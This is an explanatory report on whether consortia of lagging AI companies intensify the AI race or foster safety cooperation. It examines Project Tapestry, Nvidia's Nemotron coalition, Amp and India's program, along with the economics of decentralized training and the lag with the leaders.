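# Catch-up consortia: what happens to the AI race when lagging companies pool their resources

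## What is a catch-up consortium, and what would it mean for it to intensify racing?

In a catch-up consortium, separate firms that all trail the leaders in artificial intelligence (AI) agree to pool models, data, computing power or research to close the gap. The frontier is the capability level of the most advanced AI models at a given time. A leader is a firm at or near the frontier, and a laggard is a firm measurably behind it. Racing means developing AI faster, or with less safety effort, because of what rivals do.

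Companies pool resources mostly because competing at the frontier is expensive. *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, published by Axios in November 2025, lists three things a firm needs to compete there: massive computing power, access to data and tolerance for long losses. Training one frontier-sized model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Joint projects let firms share costs, risks, facilities and expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D*. The report also records the standard objection that such projects dampen the competition innovation needs.

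A catch-up consortium might harm AI safety by giving the leaders a stronger challenger and so making everyone hurry, or it might help by giving firms a place to agree on safety rules and check compliance. No study has measured the effect directly. The evidence comes from related areas, such as older consortia in chips and computers, the economics of joint research, formal models of races, and the record of industry safety clubs, so any conclusion about AI consortia is an inference.

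### Where the definition stops

The nearest legal concept is the "competitor collaboration" in the Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000). The guidelines define it as one or more agreements between competitors, other than merger agreements, to engage in economic activity, together with the resulting activity. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, but their distinction between a collaboration and a merger is still useful. Most mergers completely and permanently end competition between the parties, while a collaboration typically runs for a limited time and leaves its members competing in some respects. The agencies would ordinarily treat a collaboration as a merger only if it brought competitors together in an efficiency-enhancing integration, ended all competition among them in the relevant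 market, and was not set to end within a limited period, usually ten years. Unlike merged firms, members of a consortium can still race each other, and each may use what it learns from the others in its own next model.

A deal between a customer and a supplier is not a consortium either, however large. Anthropic has taken sizable investments from Google and Amazon, and Axios reported another $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia. Such investments give a developer resources without combining its work with another developer's. The boundary can blur, though, and the antitrust guidelines warned that a buyer-seller relationship does not remove the need to check whether the parties also compete. If one laggard rents chips to another and both get the resulting model, the rental is a form of pooling. Catching up without any agreement also falls outside the definition, as when a firm downloads open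 weights (a model's trained parameters, published for anyone to run) or uses distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

Standards bodies produce rules about technology, whereas joint ventures produce the technology itself. The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* defined a joint venture by its purposes, which include experiments, basic engineering techniques, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. It defined a standards development organization by its procedures: openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now planning something closer to a standards body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), their model is the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers and investment firms. The Information,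 in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety forum for leading firms, signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols while protecting their intellectual property. Members of a catch-up consortium, by contrast, join to get access to some of what the others own.

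### What members can pool

Trained models help a member most directly. A firm with a weaker model can run its partner's better one, build on it or distill it as soon as the agreement takes effect. Models, like data, can be shared without the giver losing them, but a chip-hour that one member uses is unavailable to the others. Pooled chips speed up a member only if it can use more of them when it needs them, or if the group trains one joint model instead of several separate ones.

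Data also speeds up a member directly, but only to the extent that the partners hold different data. Research findings help more slowly, because the receiving firm still needs staff and chips to apply them. Economists call it a spillover when a firm's results benefit others without payment, and one purpose of a research consortium is to get members to exchange such benefits deliberately. The antitrust guidelines listed shorter development time among the ordinary benefits of combining research.

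Safety tools, such as tests for dangerous abilities or software that monitors a model's behavior, do not make a model more capable, but they can still speed up its release. A firm that receives a set of tests spends less on building its own, and it may put the saving into safety or into speed. The list of pooled goods in an agreement is therefore an initial but unreliable indication of the agreement's effect. This ranking is inferred from how developers use each input, and nobody has measured it.

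### Who leads and who lags in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, released a new version of its Intelligence Index on October 27. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57, and the two companies held the top five places. Google's best model scored 50, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46. A month later, the commentator Michael Parekh described Anthropic and OpenAI as tied on model scores and called the frontier a two-horse race (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

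The order is different on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. In the week of November 16, Google held the first three places, Meta the fourth, and Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, the seventh, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). These votes record users' preferences, and the outlet cautions against reading them as tests of ability. It seems fair to call Anthropic and OpenAI leaders on the tests, with Google close enough that whether it counts as a leader or a laggard depends on the measure. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are laggards by either ranking, and no Chinese model made Arena's top twenty.

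The company in first place changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counted 17 changes since February 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score kept by the research group Epoch AI, with a median stay in first place of about seven weeks. "Leader" therefore has to mean a small group of firms, because if it meant only the firm in first place, companies would turn into laggards and back several times a year.

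The most current figures for the size of the gap come from AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On December 3, 2026, Raschka looked up the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached each open-weight model's score on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The frontier model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

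The 93-day figure is an imperfect measure of the gap. It grows by a day each day until the laggard releases something better, and it was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. It leaves out models that the leaders have built and kept private, so the true gap may be longer. It also uses open-weight models to represent laggards, though some laggards publish no weights. Epoch AI reported longer lags, averaging four months for open-weight models in the first part of 2026 and, in *Leading AI companies*, six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone. Gaps in points are less reliable than gaps in days. When Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader went from 3 points to 12.

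The two groups are much further apart in revenue than in months of progress. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so even a consortium that pooled all six firms' AI revenue would not close the gap.

### Three measures of racing

"The consortium intensifies racing" runs together three claims that researchers would have to test separately.

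Intensified racing could mean that the frontier moves faster, which capability indices can measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024. Faster progress counts as racing only if rivalry produced it, and the cause is harder to establish. The acceleration came two months after GPT-4 lost the first place it had held for a year, which is consistent with racing, but Epoch AI points out that it also roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a new emphasis on reinforcement learning.

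The safety share, meaning the fraction of a developer's resources that goes to making its systems safe, may fall. The amount spent on safety can still rise if total resources grow fast enough. Epoch AI's figures show Anthropic's spending on computing rising from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in late 2026. If a firm growing like that had, hypothetically, cut its safety share of computing from 10% to 5%, it would still be spending about 46 times as much on safety as before. Whether that would be more or less safe depends on how fast the dangers grew, which these figures don't measure.

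People ultimately care about total disaster risk, the chance that some developer's system causes a catastrophe, but nobody can observe it directly. Part of it is a hazard externality, the risk that a firm's speed imposes on others and that the firm ignores in its own decisions.

These three don't always go together, as two invented cases show. Each case has one leader and three laggards, and the laggards form a consortium that builds a single model. Each model's chance of causing a disaster is independent of the others'. Risk means the chance of at least one disaster per generation of models.

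| | Months to next generation | Leader's safety share | Laggards' safety share | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, before | 12 | 10% | 10% | 7.8% |
| Case 1, after | 9 | 8% | 8% | 5.9% |
| Case 2, before | 12 | 10% | 5% | 2.3% |
| Case 2, after | 12 | 10% | 8% | 3.5% |

In case 1, four models each start with a 2% risk. The consortium frightens the leader, everyone rushes and skimps on safety, and the risk per model rises to 3%. But only two models remain, so the total risk falls from about 8% to about 6%. In case 2, the leader's model carries a 2% risk and the laggards' three weak models carry 0.1% each. The laggards replace theirs with a joint model that is built with more care but is strong enough to do damage, and it carries a 1.5% risk. The total risk rises from about 2.3% to about 3.5%, even though the frontier has not moved and the safety share has risen.

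Even in case 1, the risk falls per generation but not per year. Generations now arrive every nine months, so the risk over a calendar year is 7.8%, the same as before the consortium existed. Anyone who reports that a consortium lowers risk has to say whether they mean risk per year or per step in capability.

### The two hypotheses

The argument that a stronger challenger makes everyone hurry has its clearest statement in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They start from a technological race, a contest in which the largest reward goes to whoever develops the technology first. One company cuts its safety work to gain speed. Its expected place improves, the others' expected places get worse, and they now have a reason to cut too. All end up roughly where they would have been had everyone held firm, but with riskier systems. Close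 frontrunners make this worse, the authors argue, because a firm that breaks ranks gains more when its rivals are near, and each firm therefore trusts the others less. A consortium that works produces exactly such a close rival. This is a theoretical argument, and for it to hold in practice several things must be true:

- Pooling narrows the gap enough for the leaders to notice and care.
- Coming first pays. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants sometimes do better, partly by free-riding on the front-runner's research.
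- The leaders have speed in reserve. If the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic already drives both as fast as their chips allow, a third challenger some months behind changes little.
- The extra speed comes out of safety work. A leader that responds by raising new money might keep its safety share where it was.

Askell and colleagues are also a source for the opposite hypothesis, since they recommend that companies collaborate on research. Joint work can yield shared solutions to safety problems, show each firm what the others are working on, and let them study the risks of a particular system together. Their reasoning rests on a simple condition. Let *p* be the probability a firm assigns to its partner keeping up safety standards. Keeping them up as well is the better choice when

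*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *a* is the firm's payoff if both keep the standards, *b* if it alone does, *c* if only the partner does, and *d* if neither does. Take *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2 (numbers chosen for illustration). The firm needs to be more than two-thirds confident in its partner. Now suppose the consortium guarantees careful members continued access to its chips and models, so that being the only careful one costs less and *b* rises to 1. The required confidence drops to one half. But if cheating on a careful partner is worth 5, no amount of trust is enough, and the consortium would have to change the payoffs with penalties.

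For cooperation on safety to follow from a consortium, then:

- The members must actually write safety terms. An agreement about chips and data creates occasions to talk about safety and nothing more.
- They must be able to check each other, and a member that breaks the terms must lose something it needs. Shared computing facilities might serve both purposes, since partners could see what runs on them and could shut a member out.
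- Competition law must permit the terms.
- The consortium must add something firms cannot get elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*, without pooling any capability to do so.
- The leaders must reciprocate, or the rules must be cheap enough to keep while chasing them.

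The requirement about the leaders looks the hardest to meet. Askell and colleagues are thinking of cooperation among the companies in a race, but a catch-up consortium by definition excludes the front-runners. Laggards that agree to slow down without the leaders give up the chance to catch up, which is why they joined. The two hypotheses could also both be true, since members could hold one another to better standards while the leaders lower theirs because they see the members approaching.

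## Which AI companies are pooling resources, and what have they built?

Three projects that started between January and April 2026 come closest to catch-up consortia. Project Tapestry is a plan for organizations in many countries to train one AI model together. Nvidia's Nemotron coalition gathers eight smaller AI companies around Nvidia's family of models. The startup Amp buys computing power on behalf of several labs. The projects' founding documents contain a lot about openness, independence and speed, but very little about safety.

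### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition that IBM and Meta founded, launched Project Tapestry in April 2026. By its own count, the alliance has more than 200 member organizations in 29 countries. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the startup AMI Labs, joined as chief science advisor. LeCun complains that most of the world only downloads today's open-weight models, while a few companies choose the data and the design. Tapestry's users would instead help train the model they share. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) sets the goal of a model system "more performant than any other."

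About 30 people worked on the plan in Paris on May 7 and 8, 2026. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), a country or company that wants control over its AI currently has two bad options. It can depend on a leader's model, which it can barely inspect or adapt, or build its own, which will probably be too weak for people to choose. Pooling data, computing power and talent is meant to provide a third option. The alliance wants to catch up because it holds that sovereignty (control over one's own AI) means little without frontier performance. One speaker, Ayah Bdeir of the organization Current AI, described the project as a potluck rather than a race, because each participant brings something different. Members may treat one another that way, but OpenAI and Anthropic could still see a group that aims to outperform them as a rival.

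Dean Wampler, in *What Is Consortium Training*, calls the design "N+1": one central node for training and coordination, plus tens of member nodes. Training goes round a loop:

1. The central node sends each member the current base model.
2. The member trains its copy further on its own data and its own machines.
3. The member sends back only the change in the model's weights.
4. Reviewers check the changes, merge the ones they accept into a new base model, and send that out for the next round.

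Wampler, an IBM engineer who co-leads the architecture work, also wants a version history that would let reviewers undo a single member's contribution. Members can choose to publish their data, let the consortium train on it but not redistribute it, keep it on their own systems and send only weight changes, or use it only in a private model that other members never see.

The alliance's nonprofit arm will host the base model as open-source software, and each member will fully own any derivative it builds. A board of representatives from the major contributors will govern the project. Members bring their own data and computing power, but the shared work also needs funding, which is less settled. In Paris, Anthony Annunziata of IBM, the alliance's chairman, listed four obstacles, which were funding, data, computing power, and people and governance.

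People from Nvidia, AMD, ServiceNow, MediaTek and the Chinese model project GLM took part in the workshop, but the alliance has far fewer working members. It lists the government-backed Indian model developer BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in New York, and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic. Three more organizations are joining for the next stage, namely the privacy software developer OpenMined, the web archive Common Crawl, and the mobile operators' trade body GSMA.

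Of these, only BharatGen appears to work mainly on large general-purpose models. The lagging Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. Tapestry is therefore structured like a catch-up consortium but lacks most of the companies whose membership would worry the leaders.

### Milestone Zero

The alliance completed its first test, Milestone Zero, on September 1, 2026. The test consisted of two proofs of concept and involved four sites: BharatGen in India, Monash University, and sites in Sydney and Virginia. They trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights, without moving any site's training data. The alliance next wants to go "from two nodes to many," which suggests that each proof of concept joined only two sites.

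When the sites merged their weights half as often, with the total amount of training held constant, the result was about a third worse. This is probably because each copy learns only from its own site's data between merges, so the copies drift apart and combine less well. Merging more often means sending more updates across the network, and larger models need larger updates. The alliance's summary gives neither the measure behind "a third" nor the size of the models, so the figure indicates the direction of the effect but can't be used to estimate its size in a frontier-sized run.

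Unequal hardware also hindered the collaboration. The Indian site had more chips and network capacity than the Australian one, finished processing its data first, and merged only a couple of the Australian site's updates. Any consortium with one strong member could have the same problem. A member that finishes early and learns little from the others has little reason to stay, unless they hold data it cannot get elsewhere.

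The system did handle interruptions. When one site dropped off the network, the other kept training with the latest update it had, and no site waited for another longer than a set limit.

The clearest negative result concerned culture. Tapestry's members want models that reflect their own societies, and one method is continued pretraining, which here means training an existing model further on text from the culture in question. Neumann wrote a test for the project's code repository that checks whether this works. It gives a model questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and uses the answers to place the model on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which charts how traditional or secular a society is and how much it values survival over self-expression. The test compares the original model with one trained further on ordinary text in the same language and one trained further on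 culturally grounded text. The version trained on ordinary text is the control. If it moved as far on the map as the culturally trained version, exposure to the language would explain the whole shift.

In June the AI Alliance announced progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. Milestone Zero later found that training on cultural data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. Survey answers alone would therefore be poor evidence of such progress. They would also be poor evidence of safety, since a developer could get reassuring answers about a model's values and still learn little about what the model will do.

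According to the alliance's roadmap, its first base model, a small one trained from scratch, is due at the end of 2026, along with the first member-owned derivatives. Larger training runs and early uses in industry and government would follow in the first half of 2027. A frontier-scale effort would start in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, and only if the project has enough computing power, data and capital. Milestone Zero showed that a few institutions can train a model together without moving their data, but that is still far from building one that competes with the leaders' models.

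### Who looks after safety in Tapestry?

Under the Paris design, members can do safety work, fine-tuning and deployment locally. In its launch page, *Project Tapestry* (2026), the AI Alliance promises that members' own alignment choices will "never leak into the shared global base." This protects members from having someone else's values in their models. It also means that a safeguard one member develops does not reach the others through the base model, although capability improvements can.

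The plans of two provisional working groups, described on the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical website, come closest to common safety terms. One group will decide what evidence members must produce before the project accepts a claim that a model is safe. The other, on security and privacy, lists "safety-preservation constraints" among its tasks, presumably meaning rules to keep further training from removing a model's safeguards. It will also study whether weight updates leak information about the data used to produce them.

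Enforcing any such rules would be difficult because of a principle that the project calls anti-capture. Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic, Tapestry's chief architect, wants the architecture itself, rather than promises, to guarantee that no member loses access because another party has changed its strategy. But the same guarantee rules out the obvious penalty for breaking safety rules, which is losing access to the shared model. Reviewers could still reject or undo a dangerous update, though the member who sent it would keep the model.

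### Nvidia's Nemotron coalition

Nvidia (2026) announced the Nemotron coalition on March 16. Its eight founding members are the French model developer Mistral AI, the image-generation company Black Forest Labs, the coding-tool maker Cursor, the agent-software maker LangChain, the AI search company Perplexity, Reflection AI, India's Sarvam, and Thinking Machines Lab. The coalition's first project is a base model that Mistral and Nvidia are to develop together and train on Nvidia's cloud service. The other members are to contribute data, tests and expertise, mainly for post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful product. Cursor, for example, promised test sets and performance requirements from real-world use, and Sarvam offered its experience with voice and local languages.

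Nvidia supplies the computers and benefits because the joint model will be the basis for its Nemotron 4 family. Anyone, member or not, will be able to download the model and adapt it. The members' duties are loose. The announcement lists things they "may contribute" and sets no budget, and its closing legal notice leaves timing to Nvidia's sole discretion. Members will also keep developing their own models.

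Nvidia released two more Nemotron models after founding the coalition, but neither is the coalition's joint model. On the page for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released on June 4, Nvidia (2026) lists itself as the developer and says work began in December 2025, three months before the coalition existed. Nvidia gives the same developer and starting month for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released on August 11. Both models used post-training data from as late as May 2026, so coalition members could have supplied some of it, but the model pages do not credit them as developers.

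The founding announcement calls the models "safe" only once, in a quotation from Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin. LangChain's chief executive, Harrison Chase, promised rigorous tests of what the models can do and tools for observing how agents behave. Such tools could help with oversight, though Chase presented them as a way to make Nemotron a better foundation for agents. The announcement includes no safety standard that members must meet and no arrangement for members to check one another.

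Nvidia, a supplier, leads the coalition. It also develops models, and its project with Mistral fits the definition of a catch-up consortium well. But Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic and sells chips across the industry, so it gains when more companies train and run models on its chips, whoever is ahead. A lagging company that joins such a coalition gets help from a partner that doesn't particularly need it to catch up.

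### Amp's computing grid

Anjney Midha left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to set up Amp, which would "provide compute and capital to frontier AI teams," Roof reported in *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm*. Midha compares Amp to an electricity grid. Amp uses investors' money to buy computing power from data center operators, and member labs draw on that pool to build their models. In return, the labs contribute funds or other resources, according to The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI 'grid'* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

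The pool can give its members more bargaining power and let them use chips that would otherwise sit idle. Liam Fedus, chief executive of the member lab Periodic Labs, told the Times that a group can have a far more serious conversation with data center operators than a single startup can. Amp says 30 to 40 percent of independent labs' chips sit idle, according to Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*. If ten labs had 1,000 chips each and left 35 percent of them idle on average, the group would typically have 3,500 idle chips, more than three times what any one lab owns. A lab starting a big training run could borrow them, as long as the other labs didn't need them that week.

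Amp's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026), a fact sheet from May, reports $1.3 billion in private commitments since the company was founded in January. It sets a target of 200 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 1.9 gigawatts over the next five years. The founding members of the grid are Periodic Labs, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, the voice company ElevenLabs, the model-ranking site Arena, and Sesame. Midha said in May that thousands of chips were already running through Amp. Amp provides computing power at cost to the companies it invests in and resells the excess at what Midha called a modest profit.

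For now Amp is closer to a buyers' club than a research consortium, because labs can share a chip supplier without sharing any results. But The Star reported that some members may give the others data or whole models, and that some may train models together. Those members would then form a catch-up consortium inside the grid.

Amp is a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose. Its purpose is to "maximize the world's frontier output," which is a commitment to speed. The fact sheet has no safety terms, and its main social provision is a fund, estimated by Amp at about $500 million, to pay local communities directly to help with education and other needs as AI spreads. Yet Amp may be the best placed of the three to enforce safety rules if it ever adopted any. Its members join because they cannot get enough chips on their own, so Amp could supply chips only to labs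 that meet agreed standards. Tapestry would have less leverage because its members own their machines.

### Government programs

BharatGen depends on Indian public money for its role in Tapestry. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government program of 10,300 crore rupees, or a little over $1 billion, according to Shah's *BharatGen Joins Global 'Project Tapestry' AI Consortium*. The program supports several developers, each with its own model. According to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*, Sarvam was among the first selected in April 2025, eight more organizations followed in September, including BharatGen and Tech Mahindra, and Sarvam, BharatGen and Gnani.ai launched their first models in February 2026.

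India's government shares out resources among developers that stay separate, so its program adds several new competitors to the AI race, whereas a catch-up consortium might have produced a single joint model. South Korea, Japan and the European Union also support domestic model development, and the EU does so partly through a consortium called OpenEuroLLM. In China, model developers and chip makers announced an alliance in 2025 to make their products work better together.

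### How the cases compare

The groups overlap considerably. Mistral and Black Forest Labs belong to both Amp and the Nemotron coalition. Sarvam is in the coalition and India's program, while BharatGen is in India's program and Tapestry. Mistral and Nvidia also said in 2026 that they would pool computing power for European companies and countries. Counting the groups would overstate the number of new challengers, since the same few laggards are seeking help from several of them.

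Tapestry's design is the closest to a catch-up consortium, because its members are supposed to train one model and share the gains. Its frontier-scale effort is still a plan. The Nemotron coalition includes more commercial developers, but a supplier runs it. Amp is a supplier whose customers may later choose to cooperate.

| | Project Tapestry | Nemotron coalition | Amp | IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
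| Type | Catch-up consortium in design, at the testing stage | Supplier-led | Supplier-led buyers' club | State-led |
| Main participants | BharatGen, two universities, Flower Labs, Aitomatic | Nvidia, Mistral and seven other AI companies | Six founding members, including Mistral and Periodic Labs | Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and others |
| What they pool | Weight updates, some data, research | Research, data, tests; Nvidia's cloud | Computing power; possibly data and models | Public funding |
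| Who pays | Members cover their own sites; shared funding still uncertain | Nvidia's cloud hosts the training; no published budget | Investors and member labs | Indian government |
| Who owns the result | Open base model; members own derivatives | Open model, which Nvidia builds on | By default, each lab owns what it trains | Separate models from each developer |
| Results so far | Four-site training test, September 2026 | Joint base model announced; Nvidia's June and August releases were its own | Thousands of chips running by May 2026 | First models, February 2026 |
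| Safety terms in the founding documents | Left mostly to members; two working groups have safety tasks | No binding terms | None in the fact sheet | Not compared here |

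## Can pooling close the gap with the leaders?

Pooling can probably bring a group of lagging companies closer to the frontier, but the gap will widen again unless their combined resources grow as fast as the leaders'. They also have to do better together than each could alone, which is harder because any of them can already download a model only a few months behind the frontier.

### Why pooling should help

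A developer pays to train a model once, but the cost of running it rises with every user. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for pooling on this difference. It advocates a partnership of countries outside the US and China, but the same arithmetic applies to firms. It projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Five equal partners could fund the 2026 run for $220 million each, and each would get the whole model.

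However, one run is a small part of what a leader pays for. Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on computing, about 36 times the projected price of that run, and this also covers research and serving customers. Abecassis and colleagues accept that staying at the frontier takes continuous research, not just one model.

Pooling could also make that research cheaper. Suppose five firms each test the same ten ideas, and nine fail. Together they run 45 failed experiments, when nine would have been enough. A consortium could avoid the other 36 if its members told each other about their failures. The real saving would be smaller, because firms already test partly different ideas.

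The case for pooling data is narrower. According to Abecassis and colleagues, most of the data that frontier models need is already public, and the expensive part is expert labeling. Partners could share that cost and combine specialized data that the others lack, as the Nemotron coalition hopes to do with Cursor's coding tests and Sarvam's work on Indian languages.

### How distant sites train one model

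In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips work on different examples and combine their results after every step, which requires very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years. Companies have much faster connections than homes do, but combining results after every step is still impractical between distant data centers.

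Most projects therefore synchronize only occasionally, using variants of a method called DiLoCo that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that worked like this:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for 30 steps. This took 20 minutes.
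3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones to find out how far its copy has moved.
4. Each site compresses this difference. It sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits each, and carries most of the remainder over to the next round, so that small but persistent changes get through eventually. Compression cuts the traffic by a factor of more than 146.
5. Every site downloads the others' differences, averages them and applies the average to the old weights. All sites now hold the same model again and start the next round.

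In symbols, with *R* sites, old weights *θ* and differences Δ₁ to Δ_R, the new weights are

*θ*′ = *θ* − (*α*/*R*)(Δ₁ + … + Δ_R),

where *α* sets how far the shared model moves. For most of the run *α* was 1, which, compression aside, makes the new model a plain average of the sites' copies.

The exchange took 70 seconds per round, so the chips sat idle about 5.5% of the time. Up to 20 sites, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, contributed to each round. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which took about 4.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations by the usual rule of thumb.

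Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed run over ordinary internet links. Two other projects used bigger models but apparently did not finish training them. DiLoCoX's developers worked on a model with 107 billion parameters but did not disclose how much data they used, as the newsletter Import AI (2025) pointed out. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a run with 100 billion parameters that the company Macrocosmos stopped after 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. Orion's engineers split the model across machines, so no participant needed enough memory for all of it, and trained at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place.

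Screening submissions can also waste computing power. Covenant-72B was open to strangers, and its software screened what they sent. On average, 24.4 sites submitted work in each round and the software used the work of 16.9, leaving out about 31%. A consortium of known firms could presumably avoid most of this waste. Averaging the copies of the model adds another loss, because they drift apart between rounds. Epoch AI estimates that training at eight sites takes 1.5 times as much computing power as training at one, which is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. But Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, matched ordinary training with eight separate groups of chips, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. If drift wastes between nothing and a third of the computing power, and idle time wastes 5.5%, the total loss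 is between 5.5% and 37%.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

Scale probably explains most of the remaining gap. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest frontier models, and Covenant-72B falls within the range it gave. The computing power used in such training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, models trained over the internet would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that small networks can gather enough chips to sustain that growth.

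A consortium of companies with their own data centers would have an easier task, since it would need to link only a few large sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. The run would use 10 gigawatts of power, more than six times the 1.5 gigawatts xAI planned for its Colossus site in Memphis. Distance therefore looks like a smaller obstacle for a consortium than having enough chips.

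The technique also gives laggards no advantage, because the leaders have it too. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Google and the equipment makers Cisco and Marvell are also working on networks for clusters too large for one site, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026).

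### Mismatched chips and reluctant members

Firms that pool their computers will rarely own the same chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested a mix of eight groups of chips from two generations of Google hardware. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added random variation in speed.

When the system waited for all eight groups before merging, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When it merged as soon as any one group sent its results, useful time rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. The researchers then used spare network time to wait briefly for more groups, which kept useful time at 100% and brought the score back up to 37.0.

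So software can compensate for moderate differences in speed. But consortium members may differ by much more than 18%, as the Indian and Australian sites in Milestone Zero did, and may use chips from different manufacturers.

Disagreements among members could be a bigger obstacle than the price of hardware, though nobody seems to have measured this for AI. Before training a joint model, members have to agree on its size, which languages and skills it should favor, and whether to publish its weights. A coding company and a voice company will have different priorities. The leaders keep training while the members argue, so each month of delay puts the joint model another month behind.

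Members may also keep their best work to themselves. They still compete for customers, so a firm that has found a better training method can gain more by using it alone than by sharing it with four rivals. Tests like those in Covenant-72B's software can't detect a method that a member withholds, though they can help catch sites that submit useless updates or don't train on their assigned data. The software measured whether each site's update improved the model, and whether the improvement was greatest on the data assigned to that site, as it should be if the site had trained on it.

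### How far behind would a pool be?

Take five firms that each have 8% of the leader's computing power. Together they have 40%, or 30% if coordination wastes a quarter, which is within the range of losses estimated above. Their lag is the time since the leader had as much computing power as they have now:

lag in months = 12 × ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*),

where *s* is their share of the leader's computing power and *g* is the factor by which the leader grows each year. With fourfold growth, pooling cuts the lag from about 22 months to about 10.

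The shares are invented, but the growth rate is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Computing capacity probably grows somewhat faster than spending, since each new generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar.

If the laggards' computing power grows only threefold a year, their position worsens:

| | Share of the leader's computing power | Lag |
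|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 8% | 22 months |
| Pool of five, nothing lost | 40% | 8 months |
| Pool of five, a quarter lost | 30% | 10 months |
| One firm alone, a year later | 6% | 24 months |
| Pool of five with the same loss, a year later | 22.5% | 13 months |

Growing threefold instead of fourfold sets the pool back about two and a half months in that year. Wasting a quarter of its chips on coordination sets it back by the same amount, because both multiply its share by three-quarters. But the coordination loss happens only once, while the loss from slower growth recurs every year. Pooling gives the five firms a one-time jump of about 11 months, but it doesn't change the growth rates unless a stronger joint model attracts more investors and customers.

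Better engineering would help only a little. The lag would be about 8 months with a loss of 5.5% and about 12 months with a loss of 37%.

A strong member also gains much less from pooling. Suppose one firm has 20% of the leader's computing power and the other four have 5% each, so the total is again 40%. After the same coordination loss, each small firm gains more than 15 months and the large one only three and a half. The large firm therefore has the least reason to stay, even though the others need it most, and it probably has the most know-how to withhold.

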